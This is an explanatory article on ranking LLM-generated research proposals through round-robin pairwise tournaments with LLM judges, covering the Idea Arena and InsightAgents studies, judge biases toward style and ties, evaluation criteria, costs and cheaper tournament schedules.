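# Ranking AI-Generated Research Ideas by Round-Robin Comparison with an LLM Judge: Method and Biases

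## Why research proposals are compared in pairs

Several systems now use large language models (LLMs) to write proposals for new research. Such a system takes a topic, usually searches the literature on it, and writes a plan for a new study. Many of these systems focus on topics in artificial intelligence. To find out which system writes the best proposals, developers often run a tournament in which an LLM reads two proposals on the same topic, picks the better one, and repeats this for every pair of systems.

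### What a proposal contains, and why it is hard to grade

A *proposal* describes a problem, a technique that might solve it and an experiment to test the technique. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared proposals by researchers in natural language processing with proposals by an LLM. Both followed a template with seven fields: title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. The LLM's proposals averaged about 1,190 words and the researchers' about 900. The systems that Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared in October 2026, in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, write similar proposals, and those from their own system also include the expected novelty and impact. Papers in this field call the generating system a *method*. A tournament compares individual proposals to rank the methods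 that generated them.

A research proposal has no results to check, unlike a mathematics problem, which has a solution, or a computer program, which passes or fails its tests. Carrying out the proposal would produce results, but that can take a lot of work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) needed 43 researchers, each working for over 100 hours, to execute one set of ideas.

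Asking experts to read the proposals is cheaper, though still slow. Si and colleagues (2024) paid 79 reviewers $25 per review for 298 reviews, which took an average of 32 minutes each. That comes to roughly 157 hours of reading for three sets of 49 proposals, and the reviewers did not agree much. When half of the reviewers picked the top and bottom quarter of the proposals, the other half agreed with the sorting 56.1% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reached 71.9% on the same measure, but they had experimental results. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a larger study, collected over 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers. Few developers can repeat a study of that size each time they change their system, and *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as the bottleneck now that LLMs produce ideas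 in bulk.

An LLM *judge* is a language model whose prompt contains the proposals, definitions of the qualities to assess (the *criteria*) and a format for the answer. Ma and colleagues used five criteria (novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness) and two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges covered all 100 topics in the study, while two human researchers covered ten.

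### A score or a choice

In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores one proposal at a time. An example question, modelled on the review form of Si and colleagues, is "How novel is this proposal, from 1 (many existing ideas are the same) to 10 (very different from all existing ideas)?" In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees two proposals and chooses between them or calls a tie. An example is "Here are two proposals for reducing factual errors in language models. Which is more novel, the first, the second, or is it a tie?" A *verdict* is the judge's answer for one pair, one criterion and one order of presentation.

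To score proposals, the judge must apply the same standard to each one. The novelty scale on that review form describes only six of its ten points in words, so reviewers must decide for themselves what separates a 6 from a 7. Choosing the better of two proposals requires no scale, but it doesn't show whether either is good, since one of two poor proposals still wins. Comparing pairs also takes more work. Sixteen proposals need 16 scores but form 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders to guard against a tendency to favour whichever text comes first or second.

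The idea that choosing is easier than scoring long predates language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927, and examiners have since used paired comparison to grade candidates. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites Carlson and Montgomery (2017), who found that human annotators measured several social-science concepts more reliably by comparison than by direct rating.

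### The case for pairs

In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) tested whether the same holds for language models. They took machine-written texts that people had already rated, including 16 summaries of each of 100 passages. Small open models scored each text from 1 to 10 in one run and compared every pair in both orders in another. For the pairwise run, the researchers ranked the texts by share of comparisons won. They then compared each method's ranking with the human one using Spearman correlation, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

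The differences were large. When judging the coherence of summaries, Google's 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 went from 14.5 with scores to 51.2 with pairs, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 9.9 to 40.9. On podcast summaries, the Llama model rose from 25.3 to 45.5.

There were exceptions, though. A more careful scoring procedure, with detailed instructions and an average over the probabilities of the possible scores, raised the Llama model's coherence result to 53.2, above its result with pairs, but pairs stayed ahead on the other three qualities. ChatGPT, a much larger model, reached 45.1 with plain scores. Liusie and colleagues inferred that scoring is probably an ability that only larger models have, but they did not test pairwise comparison on any model above 13 billion parameters. Their study is good evidence that weak judges should compare rather than score, but it gives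 little support for the same advice about a 2026 frontier model. It is one of the two works that Ma and colleagues cite for their choice of format. The other, *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024), reports that statistical correction of an LLM's scores did not align them with human ratings, even with human-labelled examples to learn from, and argues for pairwise preferences instead.

Neither work dealt with research ideas. Si and colleagues needed an automatic way to pick the best of the thousands of ideas their system generated. As a stand-in for expert opinion, they collected 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, with their public review scores and decisions. They first asked LLMs to predict the scores or decisions directly and found them "poorly calibrated", but gave no figure. They then rewrote the submissions in their proposal format, randomly paired accepted papers with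 rejected ones, and asked the models which of the two had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 71.4% of pairs, Claude 3 Opus in 63.5% and GPT-4o in 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking the models to reason step by step did not significantly improve the results.

A Swiss-system tournament, borrowed from chess, turns the pairwise results into a ranking. In each round, a proposal is compared with another that has a similar number of points, and the winner gains a point. After one round, the ten top-ranked papers had an average review score of 6.28 and the ten lowest 5.72. After five rounds, the averages were 6.42 and 4.69. A sixth round narrowed the gap from 1.73 to 1.30, which suggests that averages over ten papers are fairly noisy.

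This test somewhat overstates the judge's ability. The rewritten proposals came from finished papers, whose authors knew what had worked, and the decisions were public, so a model could have seen some of them in training. Si and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter of their own expert-reviewed proposals, which had no experiments behind them. There, pairwise comparison lost most of its advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 51.7% with scores and 53.3% with pairs, a difference of about one proposal. GPT-4o did worse with pairs (45.0%) than with scores (50.0%). Si and colleagues concluded that LLMs could not yet evaluate ideas reliably in either format.

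Other researchers mainly used the first half of the study. *Chain of Ideas* (Li and colleagues, 2024) cited it for the claims that LLM scores of ideas align poorly with human preferences and that LLMs do better at ranking. On that basis, Li and colleagues built Idea Arena, a pairwise tournament with an LLM judge. Ma and colleagues took their five criteria from Idea Arena two years later.

### What pairs do to irrelevant features

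The main evidence against pairwise comparison comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes unchanged, and asked again. These changes should not affect a judgment based on substance, but the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared pairs and about 9% when it gave scores from 1 to 7. All four judges, open models from the Llama and Qwen families, had this gap. The largest models were no less susceptible, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama flipping in 37.8% of pairs and the 3-billion one in 32.8%.

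A second experiment used answers of equal quality. The judges had to assess only formatting, and each answer followed all its formatting instructions, which a program could verify, so the correct verdict was a tie. When the judges gave scores, the scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared answers in pairs, they chose the explicit tie option in only 2% to 7% of cases. The prompt had told them to disregard length and order, much as Ma and colleagues tell theirs to disregard length and formatting, so such an instruction offers little protection.

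The third experiment is the most worrying for a tournament. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, made the answers of the three lowest more assertive, and ranked the chatbots again. Those three climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the shifts were smaller in a ranking derived from scores.

The 35% was measured with open models from 2024 judging answers to everyday requests, so the exact figure does not carry over to research proposals. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what it depends on by testing OpenAI models on ordinary answers and on adversarial pairs, where one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the judge agreed with people.

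| Judge | Ordinary, scores | Ordinary, pairs | Adversarial, scores | Adversarial, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Pairwise comparison is more accurate than separate scoring on ordinary material and less accurate on deceptive material, but the deficit shrinks from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest. This seems to conflict with the Llama results, where larger models were no less vulnerable, and the two studies differ in too many ways to explain the difference. Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the bad answer's weakness and chosen it anyway. They propose having the judge analyse each answer alone before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o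 mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% on the adversarial pairs but lowered it by three points on the ordinary ones.

### Ties, and the evidence from 2026

Much of the disagreement is over whether a tie is the right answer. A judge that must pick a winner will report a difference even when two texts are equal, while a judge that gives both a 7 will miss a small difference between them.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the second kind of error with a stronger judge, GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The model could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs were tied. When asked to choose between the two answers instead, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied but one answer had a higher reference rating. The pairwise judge picked that answer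 78.5% of the time, so the model could often distinguish between answers it had scored equally. But in a stricter test, which used a full round-robin of four candidates and counted the tokens each format used, pairwise comparison did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5.

Coarse scores can hide a bias as well as a real difference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, one judge's average score did not change when the recording got louder, but the same judge chose the louder version 59% of the time in direct comparisons. Coarse scores may be hiding a similar bias in part of the gap between 9% and 35%, in which case style affects scores more than it appears to.

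There is also evidence for the first kind of error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The judges' own scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they still named winners, and 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same pair. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on training language models, estimates that pairwise comparison has 4.5 times lower noise than scoring. But the judge was right only 55.1% of the time for answers one quality step apart, and 64.4% for answers three steps apart.

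None of this 2026 work on the two formats used research proposals. Qiao and colleagues tested judges on research ideas taken from reviewed conference papers. Their results suggest that the format may matter less than the information the judge has. With a plain step-by-step prompt, the judge chose correctly in 46.5% of the easier pairs. Their own system, which searches papers, web pages and code and then uses several simulated reviewers, reached 80.8% on the easier pairs and 63.0% on the harder ones.

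Comparing in pairs has still become common practice. *LigBench* (2026) rates a new idea by comparing it with published and rejected papers one at a time, and human voters in *Ideation Arena* also choose between pairs. This is reasonable for ranking the methods that generate ideas. Competing methods often run on the same underlying model, as in the study by Ma and colleagues, so their proposals may well be close in quality, which makes their scores bunch together. If a judge picks randomly between two equal proposals, the error tends to cancel out over 100 topics, but a preference for a confident tone does not, because a method that writes confidently does so on every topic.

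Comparing proposals in pairs is a defensible way to detect small differences between methods, but a poor guide to whether those differences lie in the research or in the writing. Having the same judge also score each proposal alone provides a partial check. With four methods, comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve readings per topic, and scoring each proposal alone adds only four. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports both pairwise comparisons and individual scores for its idea generator, which came out ahead in both.

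## How a round-robin tournament of proposals is run

A round-robin tournament pairs every method with every other method on every topic. The procedure comes from Idea Arena, which Li and colleagues built in October 2024 to compare their own system, Chain of Ideas, with other methods. Chain of Ideas arranges papers in a chain to show how a line of research developed, then proposes the next step. Two years later, Ma and colleagues used the same procedure to test their own system, InsightAgents, in which three simulated experts, each briefed on a different line of research, debate a proposal.

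### Topics and entrants

Li and colleagues asked ten AI researchers to pick papers that interested them from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a selection of new AI research. GPT-4o reduced each paper to a topic and a task, and the researchers checked the results, which gave 50 topics. All the papers appeared between August 1 and September 15, 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their ideas.

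The 2026 selection was larger and mostly automatic. Ma and colleagues drew 600 papers at random from 8,207 published in 2025 at four conferences on natural language processing. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to summarise each paper's research problem in at most 12 words, without naming a model, dataset or method. Removing unsuitable papers and near-duplicates left 556 topics, from which they drew 100 at random, including "Personalized dialogue generation through evolving user-specific memory". A random draw makes it harder for organisers to favour topics that suit their own system.

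Each entrant must be able to write about an assigned topic. Ma and colleagues left out VirSci, for example, because its simulated research team picks its own topic. They also had to adapt some of the systems they kept. AI Scientist-v2 normally takes a workshop description as input, so they gave it the topic instead. ResearchAgent starts from a paper, so they gave it the topic and the paper that InsightAgents had selected.

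Each study ran all its automated entrants on a single model, GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, so that a better model would not decide the ranking. But Ma and colleagues did not equalise spending. A proposal cost about 0.3 cents with AI Scientist-v2 and 10.4 cents with InsightAgents.

Idea Arena also had an entrant called Real Paper. GPT-4o extracted the idea from the paper behind each topic, with instructions to leave out any results. These ideas serve as a human baseline, but the comparison favors them because each topic came from the same paper as the idea, and its authors already knew the idea had worked.

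Each method enters one proposal per topic, though it may generate several and choose among them. In 2024, Chain of Ideas generated three, compared them in pairs as Idea Arena does, and entered the winner. It therefore chose its entry using a version of the test that would later rank it. This advantage was probably small, because Li and colleagues found that varying the number of candidates made little difference to the ratings.

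### Format and authorship

Judges may prefer a text because it has more structure, so Li and colleagues gave all entrants the same output format. They also separated the idea from the plan for testing it, and ran a second tournament for the experiment designs, judged on feasibility, technical quality and clarity.

Ma and colleagues had the judge compare one text per method, in the form that each system's official code produced. Average length ranged from 931 words for AI Scientist-v2 to 3,274 for ResearchAgent. The researchers relied on the prompt to keep these differences from affecting the verdict.

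A stricter solution is to have one model write everything. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested a way of finding research directions that make sense but that few researchers would think of. Each entrant only chose three concepts from a list of 273 taken from published papers. Claude Opus 4.7 then turned every choice into a short research sketch with the same prompt. This largely removes differences in writing style between entrants. It would be harder with a system like InsightAgents, whose contribution includes the details of the method and experiment, because a rewrite could add or remove some of them.

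The judge sees the two proposals labelled only "idea0" and "idea1", without the names of the systems that wrote them. Ma and colleagues also removed a field in which InsightAgents credits each of its simulated experts, which would have identified the source. These steps do not hide a system's writing style.

### The judge's instructions

Both prompts begin by telling the model that it is a judge in a competition and must decide which idea is better. For each criterion, the judge answers 0 if the first proposal is better, 1 if the second is better and 2 for a tie.

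The definitions in the 2024 prompt are short lists of questions, drawn mostly from the review guidelines of a machine-learning conference. The judge explains its choice in one short paragraph and then gives five digits. The prompt also includes a note, marked "very important!!!" at the end, to ignore the order of the proposals and prefer the one that is "straight-to-the-point".

The 2026 prompt keeps that note almost word for word, but has longer definitions and adds five general rules:

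- Judge the content, and ignore length, formatting and confident tone.
- Give no credit for citations, numbers or claims about earlier work that the judge cannot check.
- Keep the criteria apart, so that an unoriginal idea does not lose on feasibility for being unoriginal.
- Count a limitation only under the criterion it affects.
- Do not require an idea to beat the state of the art, since it may be valuable in other ways.

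The judge may call a tie only when the proposals are "genuinely equivalent" on a criterion. It must also write one or two sentences about specific content before each of the five digits, which makes the verdicts easier to examine afterwards. The older prompt required a single explanation for all five. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 6,000 of these explanations by what they praised or criticised. They found that when InsightAgents lost to AI Scientist-v2 on feasibility, every explanation mentioned an obstacle to carrying out the study InsightAgents had proposed, such as its scale or its need for human annotators.

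In both tournaments, the judge gives all five verdicts in one answer. This saves calls, but the judge has already argued for one proposal on the first criterion when it reaches the second. The rule about keeping the criteria apart may reduce the influence of one verdict on the next, but only a separate call for each criterion would eliminate it, which would take five times as many calls. Neither prompt requests a digit for the overall winner, despite the opening question. A method's overall rating is the unweighted average of its ratings on the five criteria.

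### Both orders, and the record

After its first answer, the judge compares the two proposals again in the opposite order. Suppose the InsightAgents proposal comes first and the judge answers 0 for novelty. If it answers 1 after the swap, it has chosen the same proposal twice, so InsightAgents has two wins. If it answers 0 again, it has chosen whichever proposal came first, so each method has one win and one loss.

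Each pair of methods ends up with a record of wins, losses and ties on each criterion, based on 200 verdicts (100 topics in two orders). For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol compared InsightAgents with AI Scientist-v2, InsightAgents scored 89% on novelty, counting a tie as half a win, but lost 148 of the 200 verdicts on feasibility. The researchers then convert the records of all the pairs into Elo ratings. Each method gets one rating per criterion, and a larger gap between two methods' ratings predicts a more one-sided result.

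### How many comparisons it takes

With *n* methods, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The number of judge calls is therefore

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × topics × 2 orders.

With one judge and one tournament, Idea Arena's six entrants and 50 topics require 15 × 50 × 2 = 1,500 calls. On the same basis, the four entrants and 100 topics in Ma and colleagues' study require 6 × 100 × 2 = 1,200 calls, which produce 6,000 verdicts over the five criteria. They used two judges and tested InsightAgents in two settings, so the total is 4,800 calls if the judges compared every pair afresh in each setting.

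The number of judge calls grows in proportion to the number of topics, but faster with the number of methods. Going from six methods to twelve on 50 topics would increase the calls from 1,500 to 6,600. The judge reads each proposal twice for every opponent. At the average lengths in the 2026 study, one judge reads about 4.6 million words of proposals per tournament, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 300 hours.

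For this reason, the human part of that study used rankings instead of pairwise comparisons. The two researchers read the four proposals on each of their ten topics side by side and ranked them on each criterion, with ties allowed. A ranking of four proposals gives the outcome of all six pairs, so each researcher had to read each proposal only once. The ten researchers who evaluated ideas for Idea Arena compared them in pairs, as the LLM judge did.

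### The results in 2024 and 2026

With GPT-4o as the judge, Li and colleagues found that Real Paper came first with an average rating of 1,115, followed by Chain of Ideas with 1,107. The next automated system, GPT-Researcher, was 108 points behind Chain of Ideas at 999. The human evaluators also put Real Paper first (1,100) and Chain of Ideas second (1,085), but Chain of Ideas led the next system by 56 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 108-point lead predicts a score of about 65% in direct comparisons, and a 56-point lead about 58%.

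GPT-4o rated Chain of Ideas only 22 points higher than the human evaluators did. The other 30 points of the difference between the margins come from its lower rating of the runner-up. The human evaluators ranked the simplest system, a baseline that gives the model retrieved papers and asks for an idea, third with a rating of 1,029, while GPT-4o ranked it fifth with 950. They agreed on the top two systems and on AI-Scientist in last place, but not on the order in between.

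In 2026, Ma and colleagues tested InsightAgents once with live literature searches (online) and once with a fixed collection of papers (offline). These are the average ratings:

| Method | GPT-5.6 Sol, online | Claude Opus 4.8, online | GPT-5.6 Sol, offline | Claude Opus 4.8, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightAgents | 1,288 | 1,262 | 1,297 | 1,264 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 1,072 | 1,122 | 1,064 | 1,114 |
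| ResearchAgent | 888 | 882 | 886 | 888 |
| Chain of Ideas | 753 | 734 | 752 | 734 |

InsightAgents came first in all four cases, and both judges gave it first place for novelty, significance and expected effectiveness. AI Scientist-v2 won on feasibility every time. On clarity, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred InsightAgents and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred AI Scientist-v2. The other three systems wrote their proposals only once and entered the same texts in both settings, so the four results are not independent.

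The automated system that ranked highest in 2024 came last in 2026, behind ResearchAgent, which it had beaten by 112 points under GPT-4o. Nearly everything had changed by then, including the underlying model, the judges, the prompt and the topics, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

Two details of the setup may have hurt Chain of Ideas, however. Ma and colleagues ran it with one chain of papers, whereas the original study used three and picked the best result. They also list its "final idea" as the text the judges read, while for ResearchAgent they list the problem, method and experiment design. If the judges did not see an experiment design from Chain of Ideas, it was at a disadvantage on expected effectiveness, which the new prompt defines partly by how well the evaluation supports the claim. Expected effectiveness was its lowest rating by far (576 under GPT-5.6 Sol, compared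 with 692 to 856 on the other criteria). A rating in such a tournament applies to a particular configuration of a system, which a competitor often chooses.

### Using the protocol to compare feedback

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SciAtlas*, used Idea Arena to test whether a database they built, which links 43 million papers, helps a model give better feedback on research ideas. They took unrefined Chain of Ideas proposals on the 50 topics of 2024 and made five revised versions of each, one with feedback from their own system, three with feedback from other reviewing systems, and one with the standard refinement step in Chain of Ideas. They then ran the official Idea Arena code with its default settings on the five revised versions and the original. With six entrants and 50 topics, this again takes 1,500 calls.

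The proposals revised with SciAtlas feedback had an average rating of 1,179, those revised with the next best system had 1,146, and the originals had 326. The 33-point gap between the top two predicts a score of about 55% for SciAtlas, so they were close. The originals trailed both by more than 800 points, which means the judge almost always preferred a revised proposal to the original. Revision may well have improved the research, but it may also have made the text more polished or detailed, and the ratings cannot separate these effects.

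The 1,179 is also not comparable with the 1,107 that Chain of Ideas had in 2024. Ratings averaged 1,000 within each of the two earlier tournaments. If they do here too, the very low rating of the originals raised the average of the five revised versions to about 1,135.

### Cheaper schedules

A round-robin requires more judge calls than other ways of pairing the entrants. The table compares it with three alternatives, using both presentation orders for all four. The Swiss system has three rounds for six methods and two for four.

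| Schedule | Calls per topic | Six methods, 50 topics | Four methods, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | *n*(*n* − 1) | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Swiss system | *n* × rounds | 900 | 800 |
| Knockout | 2(*n* − 1) | 500 | 600 |
| One fixed baseline | 2(*n* − 1) | 500 | 600 |

The Swiss system, which pairs entrants with similar records as in the study by Si and colleagues, saves the most comparisons when there are many entrants. Artiles and colleagues used six rounds to rank 38 research reports, which an automated pipeline had written after running small experiments on the generated ideas. The judge made 224 choices, while a round-robin with each pair shown in both orders would have required 1,406. However, most pairs never meet in a Swiss tournament, so their relative positions depend on results against other opponents. Each round also has to wait for the previous one, whereas the calls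 of a round-robin can all run at once.

With only a few entrants, replacing a complete round-robin with a more selective schedule saves few pairings, if any. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which ranks chatbots by having them debate each other, gives *n* log₂(*n*) pairings when a new model brings the ranking to *n* models. For 50 models, this is about 282 pairings, compared with 1,225 in a complete round-robin. For six models, it is between 15 and 16, compared with 15 in a complete round-robin.

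In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out. Arena-Lite, a method for ranking language models, runs a separate knockout for each test prompt. A good entrant can be eliminated early if it meets the best one, but a new random draw for each knockout evens this out. Weaker entrants still play fewer matches, so the lower ranks are less certain.

A knockout is also hard to run with proposals because only one can advance from a match, but the judge gives five verdicts, one for each criterion, and the more novel proposal is often the less feasible one. The organisers would need either an overall verdict or a separate knockout for each criterion. With four entrants, the two first-round matches can lead to four different finals. If the criteria produced all four, the judge would have made all six comparisons of the round-robin.

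The third alternative, common in tests of chatbots, is to compare every method with the same baseline. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 350 prompts, in both orders, for 700 comparisons per model. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package for running LLM judges, supports four benchmarks with fixed baselines. Adding a new model always takes the same number of comparisons, and the earlier results remain valid.

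This design hides the differences between entrants when the baseline is much better or much worse than they are. In Ma and colleagues' results under GPT-5.6 Sol in the online setting, InsightAgents scored 89.5% against ResearchAgent and 92.8% against Chain of Ideas. With InsightAgents as the baseline and no other comparisons, ResearchAgent and Chain of Ideas would have looked almost equal. In the full tournament, ResearchAgent finished 135 points ahead of Chain of Ideas, which predicts a score of about 69% for ResearchAgent when the two are compared directly.

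Comparing every other method with a single one is more suitable when only that one is of interest. In *Intern-Atlas* (2026), experts compared ideas a model had generated using a new database of research methods with ideas from three other versions of the same pipeline. The new version won 88%, 82% and 81% of the comparisons. These figures show that experts usually preferred the new version, but they are a poor guide to how the other three rank against each other. Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also use this design when they remove a component from their own system to test how much it matters, comparing the reduced system only with the complete one.

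A tournament can also include every pair of methods but judge only a sample of the possible idea pairs. Artiles and colleagues did this for sketches written by Claude Opus 4.7. The four methods were their own sampler, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a random choice of concepts, with 50 ideas each. Because the ideas had no topics in common, any idea could be compared with any idea from another method, giving 15,000 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 judged 360 of them. For each pair, it had to choose the sketch that was plausible enough to investigate but less likely to occur to the research community, and it could not declare a tie. It saw each pair in only one order, with the methods balanced between first and second position.

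Asking a single question keeps one criterion from influencing another, and forcing a choice gives a result every time. But a sample this small can separate only methods whose win rates differ widely. The new sampler won 100 of its 180 matches (55.6%) and Gemini won 98 (54.4%). The researchers then kept the half of each method's ideas that had won most often and repeated the tournament with 180 new judgments. The sampler's win rate rose to 72.2% and Gemini's to 58.9%, while Claude's fell from 48.9% to 27.8%. The larger gap suggests that the sampler's best ideas are stronger on this question, but the researchers chose which ideas to keep after an average of only three or four matches each, so luck played a large part in the selection.

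## What the five criteria ask

In both the 2024 and 2026 tournaments, the five criteria are named novelty, significance, clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Li and colleagues adapted the first three from the 2020 reviewer guidelines of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The last two match two of the scores that Si and colleagues collected from expert reviewers. Ma and colleagues kept the names but rewrote all five definitions.

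| Criterion | Li and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A new problem, approach or combination of familiar techniques, with a clear difference from earlier work and adequate references | The more substantive original contribution; combining known techniques counts only if it makes something new possible |
| Significance | An important idea that others are likely to use, and that handles a difficult problem better than earlier research | The contribution that would teach the field more, or remove a worse bottleneck, if it held up |
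| Feasibility | Achievable with existing technology, clear and logical, without obvious errors | The more credible way for an academic group to build the core mechanism and test the central claim |
| Clarity | Clear writing, good organisation and enough information | The clearer connection between contribution, mechanism, assumptions and test |
| Expected effectiveness | Likely to work well, for example better than existing baselines | The mechanism and evaluation more likely to meet the research objective and produce justified knowledge |

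ICML wrote its questions for finished papers. Under significance, for example, reviewers consider whether the results are important and whether the paper demonstrably advances the state of the art. For proposals, Li and colleagues replaced "results" with "idea" and dropped the question about a demonstrable advance. Their clarity question still refers to a "paper".

The 2024 definitions overlap. Feasibility covers whether the idea is "clear and logical", and novelty covers whether its difference from earlier work is clear, so a confusing proposal can lose on clarity, feasibility and novelty for one fault. Significance includes solving a problem better than previous research, which is close to the definition of expected effectiveness. Ma and colleagues removed much of this overlap. Their judge assesses significance as if the central claim had held up, and does not count difficulty against the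 idea.

The meaning of expected effectiveness also changed. In 2024, it was a forecast of whether the idea would beat existing techniques. In 2026, a proposal can win even if its experiment would refute its hypothesis, as long as the test is convincing, so the rating now reflects study design more than the chance of success. This suits InsightAgents, in which a simulated critic checks each draft for evidence that would come out the same whether or not the idea is right.

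### What is on the page and what is not

How much of the answer the two proposals contain varies by criterion.

Of the five criteria, clarity depends least on outside facts, but it does depend on the reader. ICML specifies a reader with the appropriate background knowledge. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of this dependence when they tested a version of InsightAgents that wrote from the model's own knowledge instead of retrieved papers. Its proposals cited older work, from 2021 on average, and scored slightly above the full system on clarity (53.3%, where 50% is parity). The researchers suggest that these proposals were easier for the judge to follow because it was very familiar with the older papers.

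Novelty depends almost entirely on the literature. A proposal can describe how it differs from earlier work, but a reader needs to know that work to check the description. In the study by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 expert reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. An LLM judge without a search tool can draw only on its training. This is a particular problem for InsightAgents, because the papers its proposals cite date from 2026 on average, and some may not be in the judges' training data. The 2026 prompt tells the judge to name any earlier work it knows, and to admit uncertainty rather than invent a reference. The human experts in *Ideation Arena* also judged novelty without looking anything up, although they had the titles and abstracts of the papers the proposals built on.

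The text can explain why a problem matters, but significance also depends on whether other researchers will build on the answer, which the judge has to predict. The 2026 definition removes part of this prediction by having the judge assume that the claim holds. The judge still needs to know the field well enough to recognise a serious bottleneck.

A good proposal lists what the research requires, but judging feasibility also requires outside knowledge of whether the datasets exist, how much the computing would cost and whether the techniques work as described. Feasibility also depends on who would do the research. The 2026 definition specifies an academic group, while the 2024 definition only mentions existing technology.

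Only the experiment can settle expected effectiveness in the 2024 sense, and a judge's rating can be wrong. The human baseline in *Chain of Ideas* consisted of ideas that experiments had already supported, but GPT-4o rated them lower on effectiveness (1,123) than the untested ideas from Chain of Ideas (1,152). Human researchers rated the baseline ideas higher (1,109 versus 1,078). Under the 2026 definition, the judge can find more of the evidence in the text, including the baselines and controls, but it still has to guess whether the mechanism works.

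### A proposal that needs data nobody has

An invented proposal about how chatbots change people's opinions would train a model to predict, from a single conversation, whether the user will have changed their mind a year later. The training data would be the complete chat histories of 100,000 people, matched with monthly surveys of their opinions over five years. Nobody has such data. The proposal it is compared with would run a standard persuasion classifier on public chat logs.

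Under the 2026 definitions, the invented proposal could win four of the five criteria. It should win on novelty, and also on significance, because the judge has to assume that its claim holds. It could win on clarity because it is easy to follow. It could also win on expected effectiveness, since five years of surveys would answer the question far better than a classifier, although a judge could reasonably object that a study nobody can run produces no knowledge. It should lose on feasibility. The judge cannot make the plan feasible by imagining a smaller dataset, because the prompt requires any adjustment to preserve the original contribution.

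Now suppose the proposal names the dataset and describes it as available. The judge cannot look it up, and under the general rules, claims it cannot check count neither for nor against an idea. A judge that follows this rule has little reason to mark the proposal down, so the proposal could win on feasibility as well. The definition for human experts in *Ideation Arena* favours the more realistic design "without assuming non-existent datasets", and an expert in the area would probably notice that the dataset does not exist.

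Real proposals have milder versions of it. Ma and colleagues reproduce a proposal by InsightAgents to study how much a chatbot's memory of a user should influence its answers. The study would draw 400 test cases from four existing collections, after an audit to find out whether they contain enough suitable ones. Whether that part is feasible depends on the audit's result, which the judge does not have.

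### Five measurements or one

In *Ideation Arena*, experts compared proposals from 24 systems on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity (the amount of concrete technical detail) and overall quality. The correlations between the resulting ratings were all above 0.95, where 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly. A system's rating on one criterion was therefore an excellent guide to its rating on another, which would not be expected if the criteria measured five unrelated qualities.

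The study attributes this to "general reasoning capability". On this reading, a better model finds a better problem, knows more of the literature and plans a more realistic experiment, so its proposals really are better in every respect. Examples from the bottom of the leaderboard fit this account. Some were as short as an abstract, some used generic terms without defining them, and others lacked any analysis of the problem. An expert would have little reason to prefer such proposals on any criterion.

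The other interpretation is a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. An expert impressed by a detailed proposal might also rate it as more novel without considering novelty separately. The experts in *Ideation Arena* rated each pair on all five criteria, so this could have happened there.

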